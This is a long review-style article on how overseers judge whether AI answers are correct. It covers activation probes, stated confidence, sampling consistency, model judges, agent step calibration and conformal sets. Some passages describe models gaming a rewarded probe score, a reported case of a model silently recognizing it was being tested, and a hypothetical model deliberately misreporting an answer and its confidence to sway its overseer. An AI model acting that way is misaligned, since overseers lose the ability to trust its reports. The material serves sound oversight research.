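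In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave one answer letter a probability of at least 90% throughout. In one of these traces, on the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking were less than half as common in these traces as in the others (0.020 against 0.045 per step), so they more often accompany real uncertainty about the answer.

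All of this concerns the model's commitment to an answer. The training labels were the model's own final letters, so an ideal probe would assign full confidence to a wrong letter whenever the model is bound to choose it. In the counting problem, the corresponding quantity is Mᵢ, the chance that the finished trace will end in 204. Suppose a probe always predicted the model's final letter correctly and with certainty, and the model was right on 70% of the questions. The probe would be perfectly calibrated as a prediction of the model's answer, but as a measure of correctness it would have an ECE of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.5.

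The probe's prediction can also change before the trace ends. On a question about Python syntax, the probe's probability for option B rose to 90% as the model worked through the choices. The trace then turned to a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. An overseer who took the 90% as the chance that B was right would have accepted an answer the model later dropped.

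On easy tests, commitment and truth are hard to tell apart because the model's answer is usually right. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% retained 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. This saves computation, but an overseer still can't tell from it which of the remaining answers are wrong. Kumaran's two probes on Gemma 4 are a better comparison for that purpose, because they predicted the model's choice to commit far better than they predicted correctness.

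### Taking difficulty out of the comparison

Kirin looked for signs of correctness in Ouro-RLTT. This model is a further-trained version of Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, the looped model that makes four passes for each token. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic logic questions, which give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe read activations from three layers on all four passes.

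In an early version of the test, the probe was given everything up to the line with the final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the usable answers in one set stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking a conclusion already stated in the text. The newer tests use only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and exclude attempts that state an answer within them.

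The table gives the AUROC of a baseline without activations, of the activations alone, and of the two combined.

| Questions and baseline | Baseline | Activations | Both | Gain over baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

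The question features include the prompt's length, the number of facts and rules, and the number of reasoning steps the proof needs. They also include which option is correct, because the activations also contained that information. A real overseer wouldn't know the correct option, so the baseline is somewhat stronger than anything available in practice.

With these features in the baseline, the activations' contribution shrinks to about a third of its earlier size, and the interval includes zero. Whether it includes zero depends on how the software breaks ties when grouping questions for cross-validation. Across 31 random tie orders, the interval excluded zero in 16. Early in the reasoning, then, an overseer who already knows how hard a question is learns little more from the activations about whether the model will get it wrong. This doesn't show that the activations contain only information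 about difficulty, since the information in the features and the activations can overlap, and Kirin makes no claim about how much of the signal is difficulty.

Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 such pairs from the second set, each with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe's score therefore reflects something about the individual attempt.

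The probe may be detecting haste. In a later check of a larger group of 237 pairs, Kirin looked at when each answer first stated its conclusion. The wrong answer did so earlier in 78% of the pairs. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the original 73 pairs correctly, so an overseer who can read the trace may not need the activations to find this signal.

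The comparison within questions has not worked elsewhere so far. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% in a sister model without Ouro-RLTT's last stage of training, and both intervals include chance, 50%. These results don't rule the signal out, because the GSM8K test had few errors and the sister model often hadn't begun reasoning within the tokens the probe read. Kirin also found that once several attempts at a question were complete, adding the early probe to their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about whether to withhold an answer.

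A separate experiment measured how readable information became on each pass through the loop by using probes to pick the best of several finished answers. Guessing succeeds 28% of the time. A probe at layer 8 succeeded 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. Probes could also rank answers in an ordinary transformer, so this doesn't require looping.

### Locating the step where a trace fails

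An overseer who knows that an answer is wrong still has to decide whether to have the model try again and how much of the trace to keep. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could help with these decisions in Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They collected 144,000 traces from each model on hard mathematics problems and divided them into steps of at least 400 tokens.

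To find out where a wrong trace went astray, they returned to points along it and let the model continue from each one several times. Let Vₜ be the share of continuations from step t that end in a right answer. The best reachable value is the highest share at that step or any later one:

Vₜ* = max Vₛ, over all steps s ≥ t

The failing step is the first at which Vₜ* is 0.1 or less. For example, if eight continuations from each of steps 0 to 5 give 4, 5, 0, 3, 0 and 0 right answers, the failing step is step 4. Step 2 also has no right answers, but it doesn't count because the trace recovers at step 3.

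This divides wrong traces into three groups by whether, and for how long, they were recoverable. In a capability gap, hardly any continuation succeeds even from the bare question, so trying again is unlikely to help. A near miss stays recoverable to the end. The remaining wrong traces were recoverable at the start but not after a failing step. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 53% of wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% had a failing step and 9% were near misses.

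Subhnil and colleagues first trained an ordinary correctness probe to predict whether each trace ended in a right answer. It had an AUROC of 0.81 in both models and an ECE of 0.014 in the smaller one and 0.024 in the larger. A baseline that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the trace backtracks and where the answer appears, had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage is statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised AUROC by about 0.04, so the activations do add some information, at least beyond these eleven features.

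They then counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Wrong traces missed by the probe | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Failing step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe can be well calibrated and still miss a large share of errors, because about 83% of the larger model's traces were right. For example, it can assign a wrong answer a 60% chance of being right, and a 50% cutoff would miss that error. An overseer using the earlier threshold of 0.95 would check many of these traces and miss fewer errors.

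The difference between failing steps and near misses is harder to dismiss. Subhnil and colleagues controlled for trace length, the position of the answer, problem difficulty and the best reachable value at the start of the trace. The probe was still more likely to miss a trace with a failing step than one with a near miss, by 12.5 percentage points in the larger model and 3.7 points in the smaller one.

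However, a second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations, reversed this order using the same activations, so the activations alone don't determine it. In the larger model, the ordinary probe scored a randomly chosen trace with a failing step above a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second probe. The probes also differed in design and training schedule, so their training labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

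None of the individual probes located the failing step better than a rule that ignores the activations and always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. The rule relies on failing steps tending to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through a trace in the smaller model and 75% in the larger. In the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the failing step in 46.9% of traces. A probe trained specifically to find that step averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. In the larger model, a different probe scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

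Averaging five of the specialized probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setting, but the gain under the other was too small to distinguish from zero. The probes may therefore contain a little information beyond length.

The result might have been better without two flaws. Because of an error in the extraction code, the activations for the final step came from an earlier step in about half the traces. The labels are also noisy, since they depend on only 4 to 16 continuations per point. When the researchers labeled 815 traces with a failing step a second time, 84 changed class.

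The alternative to a probe is to run continuations from points along the trace. A search over stored continuation results came within two steps of the failing step in 80.4% of traces, but this figure isn't comparable with the probes' scores because the search used the same estimates that define the failing step. The search also needed results from an average of 6.6 points per trace, with at least four continuations at each, so an overseer would have to run more than 26 continuations per trace on average.

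### Labels, weights and new tasks

A correctness probe learns any errors in its labels. Subhnil and colleagues found that their software had marked some correct answers wrong, for instance when a model wrote "true" and the answer key had "yes". When nobody can grade the work, the usual substitute is to train the probe on questions with known answers and hope that it transfers, but the results on AIME and the logic puzzles show that transfer can be unreliable. An overseer therefore needs graded examples from the new task, even if only to test an existing probe.

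Customers of closed models would have to rely on the developer for a probe's score. The developer has to retest the probe whenever the model changes, but may not have to train a new one each time. Kirin's probes for ranking finished answers worked almost as well on two sister models as probes trained on those models.

If a developer rewards a model for a good probe score, the model can learn to change the activations that the probe reads without making fewer errors. The score is then no longer a reliable sign of whether the model is right.

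A probe's warning doesn't show an overseer how to repair the answer. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a probe to interrupt reasoning models when an answer seemed likely to be wrong. The model then asked a question about its solution, usually answered by another copy of itself, and rewrote the doubtful step. The probe's Brier score improved from 0.157 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.121 in a 14-billion-parameter one, though part of that may reflect the larger model's higher accuracy. The interruptions made right answers wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones. Overseers may do better to use a probe score to send an answer for an outside check than to make the model try to fix it.

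### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its builders chose in advance, but researchers at Anthropic have also developed tools that describe activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns activations into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the method needs no labeled answers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognized that it was being tested without saying so.

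In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that tools for translating activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to serve as a primary defense. One reason for the work is that reading a model's output and trace may become less effective. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

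Training rewards these descriptions for helping to reconstruct the activations, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in them is true. A description might mention doubt about a total of 204, but it wouldn't give a tested probability of error. An overseer would still have to collect graded answers and count how often such descriptions accompany wrong ones.

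## Choosing and combining signals for oversight decisions

Once an overseer knows how often a signal accompanies wrong answers, they can decide which answers to check by weighing the resources a check takes against the harm a missed error would do.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the overseer checks every answer whose signal falls below a threshold. The threshold flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

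| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and checked | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Accepted | 40 | 810 | 850 |

The overseer makes 150 checks and misses 40 errors. The error rate falls from 10% among all answers to 4.7% among accepted ones (40/850).

Under the earlier payoffs, without the option of blocking, a check costs 1 unit and a missed error costs 20. The 150 checks and 40 missed errors cost 150 + 40 × 20 = 950 units in total. Accepting every answer would cost 2,000 units and checking every answer would cost 1,000, so using this signal saves only 50 units over checking everything.

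The earlier threshold of 0.95 for accepting an answer follows from these two costs. If a check costs k, a missed error costs m and an answer is wrong with probability e, accepting it costs e × m on average, so the overseer should check whenever

e > k/m

The average error rate among accepted answers is 4.7%, below the k/m of 5%. The threshold may still be too low, because the rule applies to each answer and those just above the threshold are the most doubtful. Suppose the 100 least confident accepted answers include 15 wrong ones. Checking them costs 100 units and prevents losses of 300, which lowers the total cost from 950 to 750. The overseer should keep raising the threshold until the error rate in the next batch of answers falls to 5%.

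### Why AUROC doesn't settle the choice

A broader signal that flags more right answers and more wrong ones can have the same AUROC as this signal. The earlier formula for the AUROC of a two-valued signal is ½ + ½(h − f), where h is the share of wrong answers flagged and f is the share of right answers flagged, so the AUROC stays the same if both shares rise by the same amount.

| | Narrow signal | Broad signal |
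|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 60% | 90% |
| Right answers flagged | 10% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Checks | 150 | 450 |
| Missed errors | 40 | 10 |
| Cost if a missed error loses 20 | 950 | 650 |
| Cost if a missed error loses 5 | 350 | 500 |

The broad signal gives a lower total loss than the narrow one only when a missed error adds more than 10 units. The narrow signal is also the better choice if the overseer has time for only 150 checks. The broad signal can't rank the 450 answers it flags, so checking 150 of them at random would catch about 30 errors, compared with 60 using the narrow signal.

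AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. If 300 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the narrow signal would still have an AUROC of 0.75, but the overseer would miss 120 errors and lose 2,650 units. The loss from checking every answer would still be 1,000 units.

### Comparing the signals

Overseers can first rule out the signals they lack the access or budget to use, then compare the rest on accuracy. The table below adds two signals that come from a second model. A trace classifier is a small language model trained to predict, from the text of a trace, whether the answer is right. A model judge is a language model prompted to assess another model's answer.

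| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Extra cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | How predictable the answer is after its trace | Token probabilities for the answer | Almost none | Close to 1 for right and wrong answers alike |
| Trace length | How much the model wrote | The trace or a token count | None | Shifts with effort settings and subject |
| Token confidence across the trace | How concentrated the next-token probabilities are | Token probabilities for the trace | Little | May add nothing to length |
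| Stated confidence | The model's assessment of an answer it has given | Text output | A few tokens | Overconfidence on hard questions |
| Sampling consistency | How often attempts reach the same answer | Repeated calls | A full trace per attempt | Errors that every attempt repeats |
| Two-attempt hybrid | Agreement and average stated confidence | Repeated calls | One more trace | Repeated errors stated with high confidence |
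| Correctness probe | Activation patterns that accompanied right answers in training | Activations and graded answers | Little after training | Unreliable transfer to new tasks |
| Trace classifier | Text patterns that accompanied right answers in training | The full trace and graded answers | One run of a small model | Weak ranking on new subjects |
| Model judge | A second model's assessment | The answer and its source material | One call to the judge | Errors that both models share |

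### Two head-to-head comparisons

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison on reasoning models in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* They collected 347,496 traces from six open reasoning models of 4 to 33 billion parameters, on medical, financial, legal, mathematical and general questions. They trained each method on questions from ten datasets and tested it on six others. The table shows results for some of the methods, averaged over the models and test sets.

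| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 0.307 |
| Probe on separate pieces of the trace | 0.598 | 0.197 | 0.251 |
| Token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 | 0.222 |
| Activations from the whole trace | 0.653 | 0.165 | 0.222 |
| Trace classifier | 0.672 | 0.160 | 0.217 |
| Trace classifier with step structure | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.211 |

Taken at face value, stated confidence did worse than no information at all. A signal that always equals 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.307 for stated confidence. (The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the other methods had learned from graded answers and stated confidence had not.)

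Reading the text worked slightly better than reading the activations, so an auditor who has full traces but no access to the network may lose little. More complex processing of the activations didn't reliably help, which suggests that the activations recorded for each piece of the trace contained limited information about correctness.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration, because different methods came first on AUROC and ECE. The evidence for this is weak, because the two trace classifiers differ by only 0.002 in AUROC, far less than the variation between models. An overseer could choose the one with the slightly lower AUROC, which has the better ECE and Brier score. The two goals did conflict during training, when selecting methods for AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration, so the researchers selected them on a weighted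 mix of AUROC and ECE.

All of these signals separate right answers from wrong ones only weakly. If a two-valued signal with an AUROC of 0.67 flagged 10% of right answers, it would flag only 44% of wrong ones. In the opening example, that means 134 checks, 56 missed errors and a cost of 1,254 units, which is more than the cost of checking everything. The benchmark capped responses at 4,096 tokens, so it provides little evidence about very long traces. It also left out sampling consistency because of the compute it requires.

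The second comparison, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), mainly covers sampling methods. Ou, Liang and colleagues tested 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval (164 programming problems). They used DeepSeek-V3 and four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and prompted the small models both to answer directly and to reason first. For direct answers, EigV and Deg, which score how similar several sampled answers are, had the best overall ranks.

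The table shows four methods on GSM8K for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, prompted to reason first. Their rankings by calibration and discrimination clearly differ. BSDetector combines agreement among samples with the model's own judgment of its answer.

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSDetector | 0.927 | 0.141 | 0.133 |
| EigV | 0.885 | 0.045 | 0.121 |
| Average token entropy | 0.657 | 0.040 | 0.194 |
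| Stated confidence | 0.575 | 0.266 | 0.277 |

Average token entropy has the lowest ECE of the four signals but barely distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. The model got about 70.5% of the problems right, so a signal that always equals 0.705 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.208, only slightly worse than the entropy's 0.194. BSDetector ranks answers best, but its values don't match the probability that an answer is correct. An overseer who can check only a fixed number of answers should use BSDetector as it is. One who needs a probability could recalibrate its values using graded answers, or use EigV instead.

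The ranking of signals also changes with the task. With DeepSeek-V3 answering directly, BSDetector had an AUROC of 0.810 on GSM8K but 0.448 on the programming problems, where EigV scored 0.414. Both programming scores are below chance, but they are uncertain because there were so few problems. A signal that works on word problems needs to be tested again before it is used on code. Neither comparison shows whether sampling consistency beats a trace classifier in reasoning models, since one left out sampling and the other mostly used small models with prompted reasoning.

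### When a second signal helps

BSDetector and the two-attempt hybrid combine the agreement between sampled answers and the model's own assessment. Whether combining them helps depends on which errors the second signal detects.

The opening example had 850 accepted answers, 40 of them wrong. If a second signal flags half of those 40 errors and 10% of the 810 right answers, the overseer makes 101 more checks and catches 20 more errors, so the total cost falls from 950 to 651 units. If the second signal instead mostly flags errors that the first has already caught, and finds only 4 of the remaining 40 while still flagging 81 right answers, the total cost rises from 950 to 955.

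Before adding a second signal, an overseer should measure its performance on the answers that the first signal accepts, because a signal with a high AUROC on all answers may be useless on that subset. The second signal also has to save more effort than it takes to run, which for sampling means generating at least one more trace per answer.

### Agents and long tasks

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, for example by searching, running programs or sending messages. "How likely is this to be right?" can then refer to the current step or to the whole task. If no later step can repair a failed one, the two are related by

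P(task succeeds) = Πₜ P(step t succeeds | all earlier steps succeeded)

If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, the task has a 36% chance of success. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates instead is correct only in special cases, such as when the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so the product is 25%. If both steps depend on the same coin landing heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds.

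They measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects within 50 steps. They used a planner to find the shortest remaining route to the goal, and marked a step as failed if it made that route longer. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs got through those steps without a failure. Failures clustered in the same runs, so more runs avoided them than if steps had failed independently.

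An agent's stated confidences cause the opposite problem when they are too high, because small exaggerations compound when the confidences are multiplied. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues grouped separate questions into chains of four and counted a chain as successful only if all four answers were right. The stated confidences had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers, but their product had an ECE of 0.36 to 0.53 on chains.

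The researchers also asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. They compared these forecasts with the product of the stated step confidences and with a baseline that used only the step number. The table gives AUROC, then ECE, on ALFWorld.

| Signal | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of task success | 0.533, 0.209 | 0.293, 0.650 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.732, 0.193 | 0.662, 0.093 |
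| Step number alone | 0.755, 0.021 | 0.768, 0.009 |

The step number predicts outcomes well because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue toward the limit. Llama's forecasts ranked outcomes worse than chance, probably in part because early and late steps were mixed. Late steps come mostly from failing runs, and Llama's confidence remained high there. Relabeling its forecasts lowered ECE to almost zero but made them nearly constant, with an AUROC of 0.498.

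Averaging over all steps can also hide errors that cancel out. On HotpotQA questions, a search agent based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 understated its chance of success by 17 percentage points at the first step and overstated it by 32 at the sixth, yet its overall ECE was only 0.125. Every agent tested was overconfident in late steps, including one based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that test covered only short tasks. An overseer should therefore measure calibration separately for early and late steps, and record whether the agent was overconfident or underconfident in each.

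Overseers who wait for trouble to show in the outcome may be too late to act. In ALFWorld runs with a failed step, the first failure came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both agents stated about 85% confidence in the action that failed. The planner's remaining route later returned to its earlier length in about six runs out of ten, but at most one in ten of the runs went on to succeed, because the agents had used too many steps on the repair.

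The chance of failure alone doesn't tell an overseer when to step in. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of intervening after a history h as

A(h) = E[utility | intervene, h] − E[utility | continue, h]

Whether an action needs a check depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely it is. Sending an email to the wrong recipient is harder to undo than opening the wrong file. If the wrong file does 2 units of harm, the wrong email does 200, and a check takes effort equivalent to 1 unit, then checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 50% for the file and above 0.5% for the email. The check on the email also has to happen before the agent sends it.

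Sampling consistency is hard to use when a model takes actions over many steps. Drawing ten samples at each of 50 steps requires 500 model outputs, and repeating a whole run ten times may send the same email ten times.

### When the overseer is a model

An overseer can read a model judge's own signals in two ways. One common method, G-Eval, asks the judge for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighting each by its token probability. If a judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5, the score is 3.9. The overseer can instead ask the judge for a true-or-false verdict and a stated confidence.

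Hsiao tested a prompt for the second method that also warns the judge that it has been overconfident in the past and asks it to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources. ECE, computed with equally filled bins, fell for all ten, for example from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. The warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and arguing both sides had almost no effect on calibration by itself.

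The warning is the same whether or not a judge is overconfident, so it could make an already calibrated judge underconfident. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful texts, the full prompt also lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points in the older models and raised it by 0.7 points in the newer ones.

The direct comparison with token probabilities covers only four GPT models, since the other companies' newest models don't return token probabilities. When the models rated summaries on more subjective qualities, token probabilities held up better than stated confidence in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This is a good reason to use stated confidence with newer models that judge writing quality. It is weaker evidence about judging mathematics or code, because Hsiao left out tasks with checkable answers.

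A judge's confidence is in its own verdict. If it calls an answer wrong with 90% confidence, the overseer should read that as a 10% chance that the answer is right, and only if the judge is calibrated on such answers. The judge may also share mistakes with the model it is judging. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It then accepts 885 of the 1,000 answers in the opening example, and 3.4% of those are wrong. If shared misconceptions lead it to accept 60% of the wrong answers, the error rate rises to 6.6%, pushing it over the 5% limit. The overseer therefore has to measure how often the judge accepts this particular model's errors.

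### Checking a signal in use

A published benchmark can help overseers choose which signal to try, but they need graded answers from the actual task to set the threshold. A fairly small number can be enough to correct the signal's scale. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, relabeling the agent's forecast using 25 graded runs lowered its calibration error in about three quarters of trials, and using 200 lowered it in nearly all of them. More grading did not make the signals better at ranking.

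The overseer should draw these samples separately for each important kind of task. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is below 5%, the overseer needs 59 randomly chosen answers with no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

These samples must include high-confidence answers. If the overseer in the opening example checks only flagged answers, they see 60 errors in 150 checks and learn nothing about the 40 errors among the 850 answers they accept. Checking a random 5% of accepted answers takes about 43 checks per 1,000 answers and finds about two errors. One batch gives a poor estimate of the error rate among accepted answers, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, but ten batches reduce that to about 1 point. Each batch prevents losses of about 40 units, which nearly offsets the 43 or so units used for checking. When combining flagged and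 randomly checked answers to measure calibration or AUROC, the overseer should count each randomly checked answer 20 times, since it represents 20 accepted ones.

An overseer may also use the signal to decide which agent runs continue. If the overseer stops every run with a forecast chance of success below 50%, nobody learns how many of those runs would have succeeded. Lin and colleagues recommend turning off this stopping rule during evaluation or correcting for the selection it causes. If letting doubtful runs continue would be dangerous, it is safer to do so in a simulated environment.

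An uncertainty signal needs a new test after a model update, even if the questions stay the same. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Qwen2.5 agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 300 questions, the success rate rose from 65.7% to 71.7%, but the ECE of the stated forecasts rose from 0.125 to 0.248. An overseer who kept the old threshold would have been relying on less reliable forecasts, even though the agent succeeded more often. Hsiao's accuracy results show that updating a judge can have the same effect.

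Developers should also keep at least one signal out of training, because a model can learn to improve a rewarded score without making fewer errors. A developer who trains stated confidence could reserve a probe for testing and never use its scores to set rewards, choose training examples or pick which version to release. If stated confidence then rises while the probe's scores stay the same, the developer has a reason to grade more answers, since the disagreement alone doesn't show which signal is wrong.

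### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction turns almost any signal into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. A simple version for sampling consistency works as follows:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers and sample the model several times on each.
2. Give every possible answer a score of 1 minus its share of the attempts, and record the score of the right answer.
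3. Sort the 99 recorded scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the limit.

If the limit is 0.8, the set contains every answer that at least 20% of the attempts gave, which in the counting problem means 204 and 198. Across new questions, the set includes the right answer at least 90% of the time. The proof requires the 100 questions, old and new, to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, but it doesn't require the model to be calibrated. Exchangeability makes the right answer's score on the new question equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%.

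The 90% guarantee is an average over questions, so coverage could be 97.5% on the easy four fifths and 60% on the hard fifth. It also doesn't mean that a set with only one answer is right 90% of the time, because a model that repeats a mistake in every attempt produces such a set. If the right answer never appears among the samples for ten or more of the 99 questions, the limit rises to 1 and the set has to include every possible answer.

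The guarantee no longer holds when new questions stop resembling the old ones, for example after a model update, a change of subject or a rule that forwards only difficult requests. Lin and colleagues note that it also fails across the steps of an agent's run, because each step depends on earlier ones. Whole tasks can still be exchangeable if they come from the same stream and don't affect one another. An overseer could then seek a guarantee for the final result, but not for each action.

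Ou and colleagues list coverage as one of three goals in their comparison, but they don't test this guarantee, because they don't measure how often conformal sets contain the right answer. Their coverage measure is the error rate averaged over different shares of accepted answers, which in their tables equals 100 minus one of their ranking measures.

### Mistakes and intent to mislead

All these methods treat an answer as right or wrong and ignore why the model gave it. Suppose the right total in the counting problem is 198 and a model reports 204 with 95% confidence. It may have miscounted, or it may have found 198 and reported 204 to influence what the overseer does next. Stated confidence can't distinguish these cases, because a model that misleads about the total can also mislead about its confidence. Agreement can't either, because a model can repeat a deliberately false answer as consistently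 as a mistaken one.

A correctness probe might flag a deliberate error if the model's activations still reflect the correct answer. But a probe trained on ordinary mistakes may respond to signs of confusion or haste that a deliberate error may not produce. Low confidence isn't evidence of honesty, and a true statement can mislead by leaving something out. To measure intent, researchers would need cases where they know what the model was trying to do, which they can't learn from right-or-wrong labels.

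Good calibration can't rule out rare deliberate errors. If a model misleads its overseer once in 1,000 tasks, this changes the measured ECE by at most 0.001, and a random check of 5% of accepted answers would miss the error 95% of the time. If an action's failure would be 10,000 times as bad as having to make a check, the overseer should accept it under the k/m rule only when the error rate is below 0.01%. Showing that a signal keeps errors below that rate would take about 30,000 checks without an error, so the overseer should check every such action regardless of the signal.
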